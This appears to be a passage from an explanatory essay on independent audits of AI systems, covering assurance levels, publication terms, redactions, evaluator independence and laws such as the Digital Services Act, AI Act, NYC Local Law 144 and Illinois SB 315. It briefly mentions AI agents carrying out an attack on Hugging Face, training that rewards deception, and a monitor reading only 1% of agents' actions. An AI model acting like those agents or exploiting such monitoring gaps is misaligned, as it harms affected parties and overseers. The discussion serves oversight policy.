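| AAL-1 | Draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes. It matches the best current practice and is the proposed starting point for frontier AI in general. |
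| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | It is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and examine its systems and procedures more fully | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the conclusions | Not yet |

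Under this scheme, the auditors' access should match the level of confidence they are meant to provide. It may include the inside of the model, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. A company that withholds much of this could still have an audit, but could not honestly advertise it as a higher-level one. The company therefore has some reason to open its records, but only if its customers or insurers ask for a particular level.

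If AAL-4 is not yet feasible, no auditor can currently rule out serious deception by a frontier developer, even with a code review.

A single level for the whole audit might still mislead readers. In the pharmacy case, the inspector could have strong evidence about the chatbot's answers to ordinary questions but only the vendor's word about its training data. If her report gave only "AAL-1", readers might trust both conclusions equally. Some might think level 1 was the highest grade. She should state the evidence for each important finding next to that finding, as well as the overall level.

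Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They want findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For instance, the result of the 3,000 questions should lapse when the vendor changes the model, its standing instructions or its filters. An inspector who cannot see the code may not notice such a change, so the contract should require the vendor to tell her.

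### Decline, narrow the claim or state the gap

An inspector who cannot review the code has three honest choices. She can decline the inspection, narrow the claim to what her evidence supports, or keep the original question and say which part she could not answer.

She should decline if the question depends almost entirely on the missing evidence. Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to know whether the vendor trained the chatbot on customers' private conversations, and the vendor withholds the training code, the data and access to its engineers. Any report would consist mostly of the vendor's own assurances, and the inspector's name would make them look better supported than they were. She could write:

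> "The pharmacy chain asked us to check whether the vendor trained its chatbot on customers' private conversations. We cannot check this without the training code, the training data or interviews with the engineers. The vendor declined to provide any of them, so we have not carried out the inspection. Our decision does not mean the vendor used the conversations."

Narrowing the claim works well when the remaining question is still useful to the commissioner. The pharmacy chain has to agree to the change, because it may have no use for an answer to a different question. The new claim should name the version, the dates, the kind of input and the kind of failure:

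> "Between 5 and 16 October 2026 we put 3,000 questions to version 4.2 of the chatbot. We drew them at random from customers' September questions. Two pharmacists read every answer and found no dangerous advice about doses. If the chatbot gave such advice in answer to more than one in 1,000 questions of this kind, our test would very probably have found an example. We did not test attempts to trick the chatbot, and our result does not apply to later versions."

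A narrow claim can be accurate and still conceal the fact that somebody asked a broader question. If the vendor's refusal matters to the people who rely on the system, the inspector should keep the broader question in the report and state the gap. For the hiring tool, she might write:

> "The employer asked us whether the tool treats men and women equally. In 4,000 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's first name, we found no meaningful difference in the scores. The vendor did not let us see the source code or the training data, and it gave us no results for real applicants. We therefore do not know whether the tool uses other details that reveal an applicant's sex, or whether men and women who apply for the same job pass at similar rates."

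She should avoid shortening this to "we found no evidence of discrimination", because that would also be true if she had run no tests.

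## Who decides what is published, and when?

The vendor of the pharmacy's chatbot would probably be happy to publicize that the chatbot passed a test of 3,000 questions, but it might be less willing to disclose that nobody tried to trick the chatbot. If the contract lets the vendor approve the text, it can ask the inspector to leave that out, and she may have to choose between publishing a misleading report and publishing nothing.

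### Six arrangements

The table runs from the most open arrangement to the least.

| Arrangement | Who reads what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone reads the whole report as soon as the inspector finishes it. | Mistakes and dangerous details go out too. |
| Publication after fact-checking | Everyone reads the whole report, but the inspected party first points out errors. | The company may present a disagreement about the conclusions as a factual error. |
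| Publication with redactions | Everyone reads the report with some passages removed. | Readers cannot check a conclusion that rests on a missing passage. |
| Public summary, confidential full report | The public reads the main conclusions, and a board or client reads everything. | Whoever writes the summary decides what to emphasise. |
| Report to a regulator only | Officials read the whole report. | The public depends on the officials to act. |
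| Private report | The inspected party or the client reads it. | Other people may never learn that the inspection took place. |

The order is only a rough guide to how much readers learn, since they can learn less from a heavily redacted report than from a candid summary. A private report can't reassure anyone outside the company, but it may do more good than a public one if the company fixes the problems the inspector found. The AstraZeneca audit, for example, was for the company's own managers, who could change its procedures.

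### Correcting, redacting, delaying and vetoing

Suppose the inspector finds dangerous advice in 12 of the chatbot's 3,000 answers and sends the vendor a draft. Contracts often call what happens next a "review", a word that could cover four different rights:

- With a right to correct facts, the vendor can show her that the pharmacists misread the dose in two of the answers. She checks, agrees and changes 12 to 10.
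- With a right to redact, it can remove the wording of a question that reliably produces dangerous advice.
- With a right to delay, it can hold the report back for a month while its engineers repair the chatbot.
- With a right to veto, it can stop the report altogether.

The right to correct facts is safe only if the inspector decides whether to accept a correction. The rights to delay and to redact can become a veto if the contract sets no limits. A vendor that may delay the report "until the fault is repaired" can keep it private for years by not finishing the repair. If the contract lets the vendor redact "confidential information" but doesn't define the term, the vendor can remove the figure of 12.

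Companies can also influence a report without using any of these rights. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face together. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received more than a thousand logs of the agents' runs. After OpenAI commented on the draft, the two nonprofits changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stated that, apart from the exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions.

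The comments may have improved the report, since people who know a system can tell when a sentence gives the wrong impression. But a change of emphasis can matter as much to readers as a change of fact, and readers cannot judge a change of emphasis without seeing the earlier draft.

METR dealt with a related problem more openly in May 2026. METR (2026) had reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risk that AI might automate research and development (R&D), and Anthropic planned to revise the report. METR published one review of the version it first received and another that took account of the expected changes, so its original criticism would remain public after any revision. It recommended that readers use the first review.

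### What Reuters found in October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, cited two unnamed people familiar with the discussions who said that, in private negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

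The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people described proposals to prevent this, under which company employees would observe the evaluators at work and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time.

A company observer might stop an evaluator from copying a file, but staff may also say less in interviews with a colleague in the room. The ban on working at two companies is reasonable for individuals, but if it covered whole organisations, METR would have to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, and few others could take its place.

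The companies' position seems to have changed during the talks. According to Stan's (2026) summary of the Reuters findings, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies still wanted strict control over publication on 5 October. By 8 October, one of the sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

The two companies gave Reuters different accounts. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to conclude and publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new organisations while they learned how its models worked.

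Inexperienced evaluators may well misunderstand a model, but a right to comment on their report would let Anthropic explain their mistakes. A right to approve the report would also let Anthropic block one that contains no mistakes. This approval requirement would apply to evaluators who have not yet had a chance to show that they will publish bad news.

OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts. Its terms had been different a year earlier. In August 2025 METR disclosed in its report on GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text.

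Reuters also saw contract documents, but Stan and Radar Digital summarize them differently. Stan writes that one contract that AI companies already use lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital writes that certain contracts prevent this. Radar Digital's version seems more likely, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept a right to remove non-public information from METR's reports.

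Another person, who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators, told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A contract that protects "trade secrets" and guarantees the publication of "key findings" doesn't settle whether a key finding that is also a trade secret can be published.

### METR at Anthropic

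Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

METR had already moved away from the GPT-5 terms earlier in the year, when it gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI no right to approve the public text of its Frontier Risk Report on them. METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The companies could still remove or anonymise their own non-public information. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting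 supporting details were removed without a note.

The Anthropic assessment, published on 5 November, tested the newer terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

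This reason was probably sincere. METR was measuring how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and a rival would like to know which uses of AI produce the largest gains. The same information would help outsiders decide whether METR was right. Without it, they have to trust METR's judgement. That is harder because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

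Anthropic did let METR publish a disagreement. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company with a veto might well have blocked that conclusion.

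Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that conclusions alone are not enough because the study of how people might lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine its developers. She worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before there are clear claims to verify, and argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement.

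Her argument applies less to established tests. A reader can accept that a lift passed its inspection without seeing the measurements, because engineers agree on how to test a lift. But when the inspector had to invent the method, other researchers need to see enough of the evidence to find the method's faults. The parties could at least publish ranges instead of exact figures, or let a second cleared team study the redacted material and say publicly whether it reached the same conclusion.

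### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue, an American company, sells software that interviews job applicants on video and scores their answers. Its earlier assessments also analysed applicants' faces. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission.

HireVue hired ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to examine its software. The commission covered only ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers, such as recent graduates.

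In a January 2021 press release, HireVue announced the result and said it had stopped using facial analysis. It quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue offered the report on its website, but people had to give their details and accept conditions on its use before downloading it. Most people who heard about the audit therefore knew only what was in the press release.

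Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, read the report and argued in the magazine *Fast Company* that it did not support the conclusion that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased. ORCAA had studied one use of the software, and had not examined the facial analysis or the predictions of employees' performance that people had criticised. HireVue announced the audit and the end of facial analysis together, which made it easy to assume that ORCAA had examined the facial analysis too.

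The press release could quote ORCAA accurately and still mislead readers, because "the assessments" referred to only a few products in the report but could be read as all of them in the announcement. HireVue did more than many companies by commissioning an audit and letting outsiders read it. The problem was the conditions on downloading the report, which made it harder for journalists and applicants to compare it with the announcement.

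It would have helped if the contract had required HireVue to publish the audit's scope beside any quotation from the report, and had let ORCAA publicly correct misleading descriptions. Without that right, an auditor may be unable to object publicly when a client uses her name to support a claim she never tested.

### Which reasons justify secrecy?

Trade secrecy can justify withholding a detail, such as a training method that saves a developer $50 million, for as long as the detail remains secret and valuable. Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. The inspector can still report her conclusion, for example that training rewarded deception, without explaining how the company made training cheaper. If the conclusion itself would reveal the method, the contract should set a date to review the redaction, perhaps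 after two years.

How long an inspector should withhold details from attackers depends on whether anyone can fix the weakness. If a certain phrase switches off a chatbot's filters, the developer can block it, and the inspector can publish the phrase afterwards. No fix can protect people from instructions for making a dangerous virus, so the report should never include them. It should also leave out any trick that works on a model people have already downloaded, because the developer can't update their copies. In all these cases, the inspector can still publish that the weakness exists and how serious it is.

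A request for time to repair a fault justifies only a delay in publication. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days before they reveal a flaw, but that custom suits flaws that harm people only after an attacker learns of them. If the pharmacy's chatbot is recommending dangerous doses, customers are already at risk, and waiting 90 days to tell them would be indefensible. The vendor should immediately warn them or switch off that part of the service, even if the full report comes later.

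Companies also worry about premature or mistaken findings. If an inspector falsely claimed that a hiring tool discriminates, the vendor could lose customers within a day, and few of them would read the correction. This justifies a short wait while the inspector checks her work and the company comments. If they still disagree, she can print the company's reply beside her finding, but the company should not be able to block findings it considers wrong.

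Mistakes can also favour the company. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative when summarising a staff survey. METR considered the survey weak evidence in any case, partly because the sample was small. Outsiders who saw only a company's summary could not detect such an error.

From the public's point of view, legal exposure is the weakest reason for withholding a report. If an inspection finds that a hiring tool rejects qualified women, those women could use the report in court, which is why the vendor would want to keep it private. A brief delay might be fair while the vendor takes legal advice, or while publicity could harm an official investigation. Permanent secrecy would protect the vendor and deny that evidence to the people it harmed. But lawyers who expect every report to become evidence may advise the vendor never to commission one.

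### Selective release, silence and refusal

A company that controls publication can also choose which report to publish. Suppose a hiring tool has a serious fault that any single inspection has a 30% chance of missing. If the vendor commissions one inspection and must publish the report, it has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it privately commissions four independent inspections, the chance that at least one report is clean is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. The vendor can then publish a clean report, which may be entirely honest, and withhold the others.

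A company can also choose what to publish from within a single report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

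The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to the line and how uncertain the company was about which side it was on. Readers learned this only because METR had seen the private version and could publish the comparison.

An inspection whose results are never published is harder to detect than one whose results are published selectively. The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report, for example, could withdraw without a public announcement. If only companies that expect a good result stay until the end, the published reports will make the industry look safer than it is.

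If publication is guaranteed, developers may refuse to let inspectors in. A company that suspects a problem has the most to gain from an outside inspection, but publishing the findings would also hurt it most. If it would agree only to a private inspection, and would fix what the inspector found, insisting on publication could leave the public worse off.

Developers may be less easily deterred than this suggests. In May 2026 METR published its view that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Five months later Anthropic gave METR's team employee-like access. This is only one case, and the criticism was fairly mild, because METR used other evidence to agree that the risk was very low. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release might have had a different effect.

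A sensible compromise is to let developers commission private inspections for confidential advice. If a developer later cited the inspection to customers, investors or the press, it would have to release the report, with any justified redactions. Under such a rule, HireVue could not have quoted from ORCAA's report while restricting access to the rest.

### Registers, deadlines and marked redactions

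Medical researchers register trials before starting them, so that others can notice when results never appear. AI inspectors could do the same, with a public entry naming the inspector, the inspected party, the system and version, the questions and the report's due date. In the example with four inspections, readers would see four entries but only one report, and would ask about the other three.

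A register discourages silent withdrawal without forcing anyone to publish the findings. A company could still commission unregistered inspections, so customers and regulators would have to disregard them. The entry also has to be specific, because one that described the inspection only as "a review of model safety" would let the parties drop an awkward question later without anyone noticing.

Deadlines prevent a vendor from using a right to delay publication to block it altogether. For the chatbot, the contract could give the vendor ten working days to correct facts and 30 days to propose redactions, both starting when it receives the draft. If it missed a deadline, the inspector could publish. The contract might allow a delay of up to 90 days for a fault that attackers could exploit, after which the inspector would publish the finding without the details of the attack. She would also need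 the right to warn people sooner if they were in immediate danger.

Every redaction should leave a visible mark. The inspector could replace a missing passage with a note like this:

> "The developer removed 40 words here that describe a training method, which it regards as a trade secret. Our third conclusion depends partly on this passage. The developer will reconsider the redaction in November 2028."

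METR did something similar in the Anthropic assessment, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. In such cases, naming a general category is better than saying nothing, because readers can then tell that the conclusion rests on information they haven't seen.

Somebody other than the company should also check whether the redactions are justified. When METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic risk report, it saw drafts with and without the redactions and commented briefly on the company's choices. But a company can avoid this check by leaving evidence out of its report altogether. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but there were no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, and METR did not review whether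 it was appropriate to exclude that evidence. The contract should therefore ask the inspector to judge important omissions as well as redactions.

Even when the findings stay private, the parties can publish the terms. Northeastern University's publication of the pymetrics contract shows that this is practical.

The American government has taken the opposite course with its voluntary framework for evaluating advanced AI models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce key documents.

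A government may have good reason to hide its test questions, but it has much less reason to hide who receives the results, who may remove parts of them and how long they can stay private. Unless it discloses those terms, an outsider who hears that a model was tested under the framework cannot tell whether a bad result would ever have become public.

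## Which of these terms do laws and public commitments already fix?

Some laws already fix a few of these terms. The European Union has the Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms and search engines, and the AI Act, along with a voluntary code of practice that supplements it. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated hiring tools. From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require yearly audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump in which they promised to bring in outside auditors.

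| Instrument | Who commissions the inspection? | Independence | Access | Secrets | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | The platform, every year | No conflicts of interest, no related consulting for a year before or after, no fee that depends on the result | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | Auditors keep them confidential, and the platform may cut them from the public version. | The report, within three months |
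| AI Act | The European Commission, when it has grounds | Outside experts must be independent of every AI provider. | The model, including its source code | Officials and experts must protect them. | No duty to publish |
| EU code of practice | A developer that has signed the code | Evaluators must not depend on the developer. | Enough access, information and time for the tests | Evaluators agree to protect them. | Available reports go to the Commission's AI Office. |
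| Local Law 144 | The employer or, often, the vendor | No part in making or using the tool, and no job with or financial interest in the employer or vendor | None guaranteed | No special rule | A summary of the results, before the employer uses the tool |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, every year from 2028 | No financial interest in each other, no pay that depends on the result | All "reasonably necessary" materials | The developer may impose security rules and make redactions. | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days |
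| White House accord | The company | "Independent", with no definition | None specified | Not mentioned | None. Reports go to a committee of the board. |

### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers the algorithms that choose which posts and advertisements people see, though it is not mainly a law about AI. Auditors must check at least once a year whether each of these services meets its obligations and give a clear opinion (EU Reporter, *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*).

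Under Article 37 of the Act, the platform chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did, but the Act limits the choice. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the main condition. The auditor must have no conflict of interest with the platform. In the 12 months before the audit, it must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit, and it must promise not to sell such services in the 12 months afterwards. The fee cannot depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, compared with three in Gujarat.

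The Commission's more detailed audit rules, available on EUR-Lex, let a platform hire several auditors or a consortium, for example when one firm knows accounting and another understands how algorithms spread illegal content. Every member of a consortium and every subcontractor must meet the independence conditions. The rules also direct the platform to take particular care that its auditor is not selling it other services. The platform is therefore the first to check for conflicts, even though it may prefer not to find any. The Commission supervises the platform and can object later.

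The platform must give the auditor all relevant data, let it into the premises, answer its questions and not put undue pressure on it. The rules on EUR-Lex require the auditor to reach its opinion with "a reasonable level of assurance", which in accounting means high but not absolute confidence. If the auditor could not examine something, it must explain why in its report. Transluce had to negotiate with OpenAI for a similar right.

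The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it. The European Commission hopes that the published reports will let the public compare platforms. The platform may remove confidential information and details that could weaken its security, endanger the public or harm its users. It must still send the complete version to the Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for each removal. The platform therefore decides what to remove knowing that officials, unlike readers of the public version, can judge whether each removal was fair.

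### Inspections under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and to enforce its requests with fines. It does not inspect every model on a timetable, but Article 92 allows an evaluation when a provider's documents are not enough to settle whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

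The Commission can do the evaluation itself or appoint outside experts, who may come from the panel. These experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not only the company under inspection. Someone who works for OpenAI therefore could not evaluate an Anthropic model. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, would only require disclosure. Panel members must also publish a declaration of their interests.

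Under the Act, the Commission may request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, expressly including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. Before making a formal request, the Commission can talk to the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. These talks may narrow the request or make it unnecessary.

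Article 78 obliges the officials and experts to protect trade secrets, including source code, except in the cases covered by Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, such as revealing misconduct in the public interest. The Act doesn't oblige the Commission to publish its evaluation. The public may therefore learn of a fine or a restriction without seeing the evidence, and a company that passes may have nothing official to show its customers.

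The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 covers routine outside testing. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, though Meta declined to when it was published. Signatories that develop the most powerful models agree to have qualified external evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could find nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable while inspectors are scarce, but a developer could also fail to find anyone qualified because it offers poor terms.

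The developer chooses these evaluators, who must not depend on it financially or otherwise and must be free to reach their own conclusions. Under the code, they should have adequate access to the model and to information about it. For most of the serious risks, the code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time. Apollo Research had three days with OpenAI's Astra, which shows how far practice can fall short of a proper test as the code describes it. This does not prove a breach, since the 20 days are only an example and other evaluations might count towards the code.

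Signatories also promise to give some outside researchers free access after a model's release and not to sue those who follow the rules. Except in unusual cases, signatories may not delay publication of a flaw for more than 30 working days after learning of it. Researchers in the EU scheme therefore get much of the safe harbour they have requested elsewhere, but only from companies that sign and only if those companies accept them.

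### Hiring tools in New York City

Local Law 144 forbids employers in New York City from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The employer is responsible for ensuring that the audit is done, but the tool's vendor may arrange one for all its customers.

The city's rules bar people from auditing a tool if they have helped to use, develop or distribute it, work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a direct or substantial indirect financial interest in either. The rules set no waiting period, so someone who left the vendor a month earlier could do the audit, provided she had no part in the tool. They also don't require auditors to have a licence or any particular training.

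The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the proportion of applicants the tool selects, or scores above the median, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. She then calculates the ratios used in the four-fifths rule. The law gives her no right to see the code or speak to the developers. If there are too few real applications for a meaningful calculation, she may use test data.

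Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary with these figures, the source of the data and the date of the audit. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. If a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants, the employer must publish the ratio of 0.5, but this law still allows it to use the tool. A rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination case under other laws, so an employer with a bad result has a reason to avoid publishing it.

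### What happened when people looked for the audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how well this worked. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and the notices employers must give applicants. Only 18 employers, fewer than 5%, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice.

The study could not establish whether the roughly 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use an automated tool, or it might have decided that the law does not apply to its tool, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a score counts if it is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer that tells its recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several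 can therefore decide that it needs no audit, and outsiders cannot check what the recruiters do. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit could mean either that the employer is breaking the law or that it has nothing to publish.

Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, the minimum under the four-fifths rule. Perhaps most hiring tools meet it, but the published audits would look equally good if employers with worse results had stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not cover them.

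The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied largely on complaints to enforce the law and had received only two. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, the helpline failed to route 75% of their calls correctly.

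The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They could call these cases only "potential" because they faced much the same problem as the students. But a regulator can ask an employer what software it uses and how, and it seems the department seldom did. A law could reduce the problem by requiring every large employer to file a short statement, even if only to say that it uses no tool covered by the law. The regulator could then investigate whether the statement was true, which it can't do with an empty web page.

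### Frontier developers in Illinois

Illinois goes further and requires companies that build the most powerful models to undergo independent audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this requirement as unique, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that similar laws in California and New York require no independent audit. The Illinois law, SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It would not cover a developer whose models all used less computing power, even if they were very capable.

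From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, such a developer must hire a third party every year to audit whether it has met the law's duties to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on new models. The framework must explain how the company handles catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The audit does not cover discrimination in hiring, for instance.

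Under SB 315, the auditor reports whether the developer followed its own framework and recommends how it can comply better. She does not have to decide whether the model is safe, and she has no express duty to judge whether the framework is strict enough. If a framework calls for two days of tests before release and the company runs two days of tests, the auditor would have to report that the company followed its framework, even if she thought two days was far too short.

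**Who may audit.** The first version of Illinois bill SB0315 left open who could serve as an auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that Senator John Curran objected because he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Amendments in May 2026 require auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists Curran as a co-sponsor from 27 May, the day the House passed the bill by 110 votes to none.

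Anthropic's recommendations helped shape the amendments, so a company that the auditors will examine influenced the rules for choosing them. That doesn't make the rules bad, and a developer knows what an audit involves. A representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected, telling the Senate committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The objection is fair for the duty to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", since frontier AI has few of them. But the shortage would also affect a voluntary audit, and a legal deadline may encourage people to write the standards.

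Under the conflict rule, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. Because Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, Goodfire presumably could not audit Anthropic, but the rule would not prevent it from auditing OpenAI. The rule sets no waiting period for former employees and lets auditors sell the developer other services, so a consulting firm could help write a framework in 2027 and audit it in 2028. The audit report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts. If a court read the ban on financial interests as covering the audit firm but not its staff, Joan Tilley's $400,000 of shares might require only disclosure.

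**What the auditor may see.** Under SB 315, the auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may make the auditor work on its premises, limit note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality, much like the precautions for source code in lawsuits. The law does not mention interviews or the right to run tests on a model, so an auditor who wants either should put it in her contract.

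The law also names nobody to settle disputes over what is "reasonably necessary". Only the state's Attorney General can sue under it, so an auditor who thinks the developer is withholding records cannot. The fine for failing to have a proper audit is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues expect a thorough audit to cost about as much as the first fine, so the fine alone would not persuade a rich company to have one, though the publicity might.

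The developer must publish the report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. METR had to negotiate for the right to tell readers about Anthropic's redactions.

The developer writes the summary, much as HireVue wrote the press release about its own audit. Illinois, however, prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. The Attorney General could therefore act against a company that described a narrow audit as proof that it had followed every safety rule.

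Illinois officials may see no more of the report than the public does. The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires the developer to send them the redacted report, and their right to request access is also subject to redactions. However, another clause exempts any unredacted report they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected them to obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit. The Digital Services Act is stronger here because regulators automatically receive the complete report, including what the company has hidden from the public. The Illinois text does at least preserve the evidence, since the developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

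### The White House accord

The six signatories of the White House accord will have to find outside auditors a year before the Illinois audits begin. President Trump signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

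The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor what their models can do, for example in cyberattacks or with biological weapons, and an internal team will check that this monitoring works. An outsider will then separately assess whether the controls "are operating as intended" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). An independent committee of each company's board will receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

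The company decides what its controls are intended to do. If it designs a monitor to read 1% of its agents' actions, and it does, the control is working as intended, even though an attack like the one on Hugging Face might take place in the other 99%. A good auditor would point this out, but the accord doesn't require an opinion on whether the controls are strong enough.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some:

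- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

A company may sign a contract with its auditor a month before it finishes the standards the auditor is supposed to apply, so the contract should let the auditor revise the scope in February. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, announce that it had kept its promise, and still have no results a year later.

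The auditor's task may also have changed. The accord asked for assessments of the company's controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor will now help "monitor model safety", which sounds like continuous work on the models themselves. An accounting firm might be able to assess controls well but be unable to monitor models.

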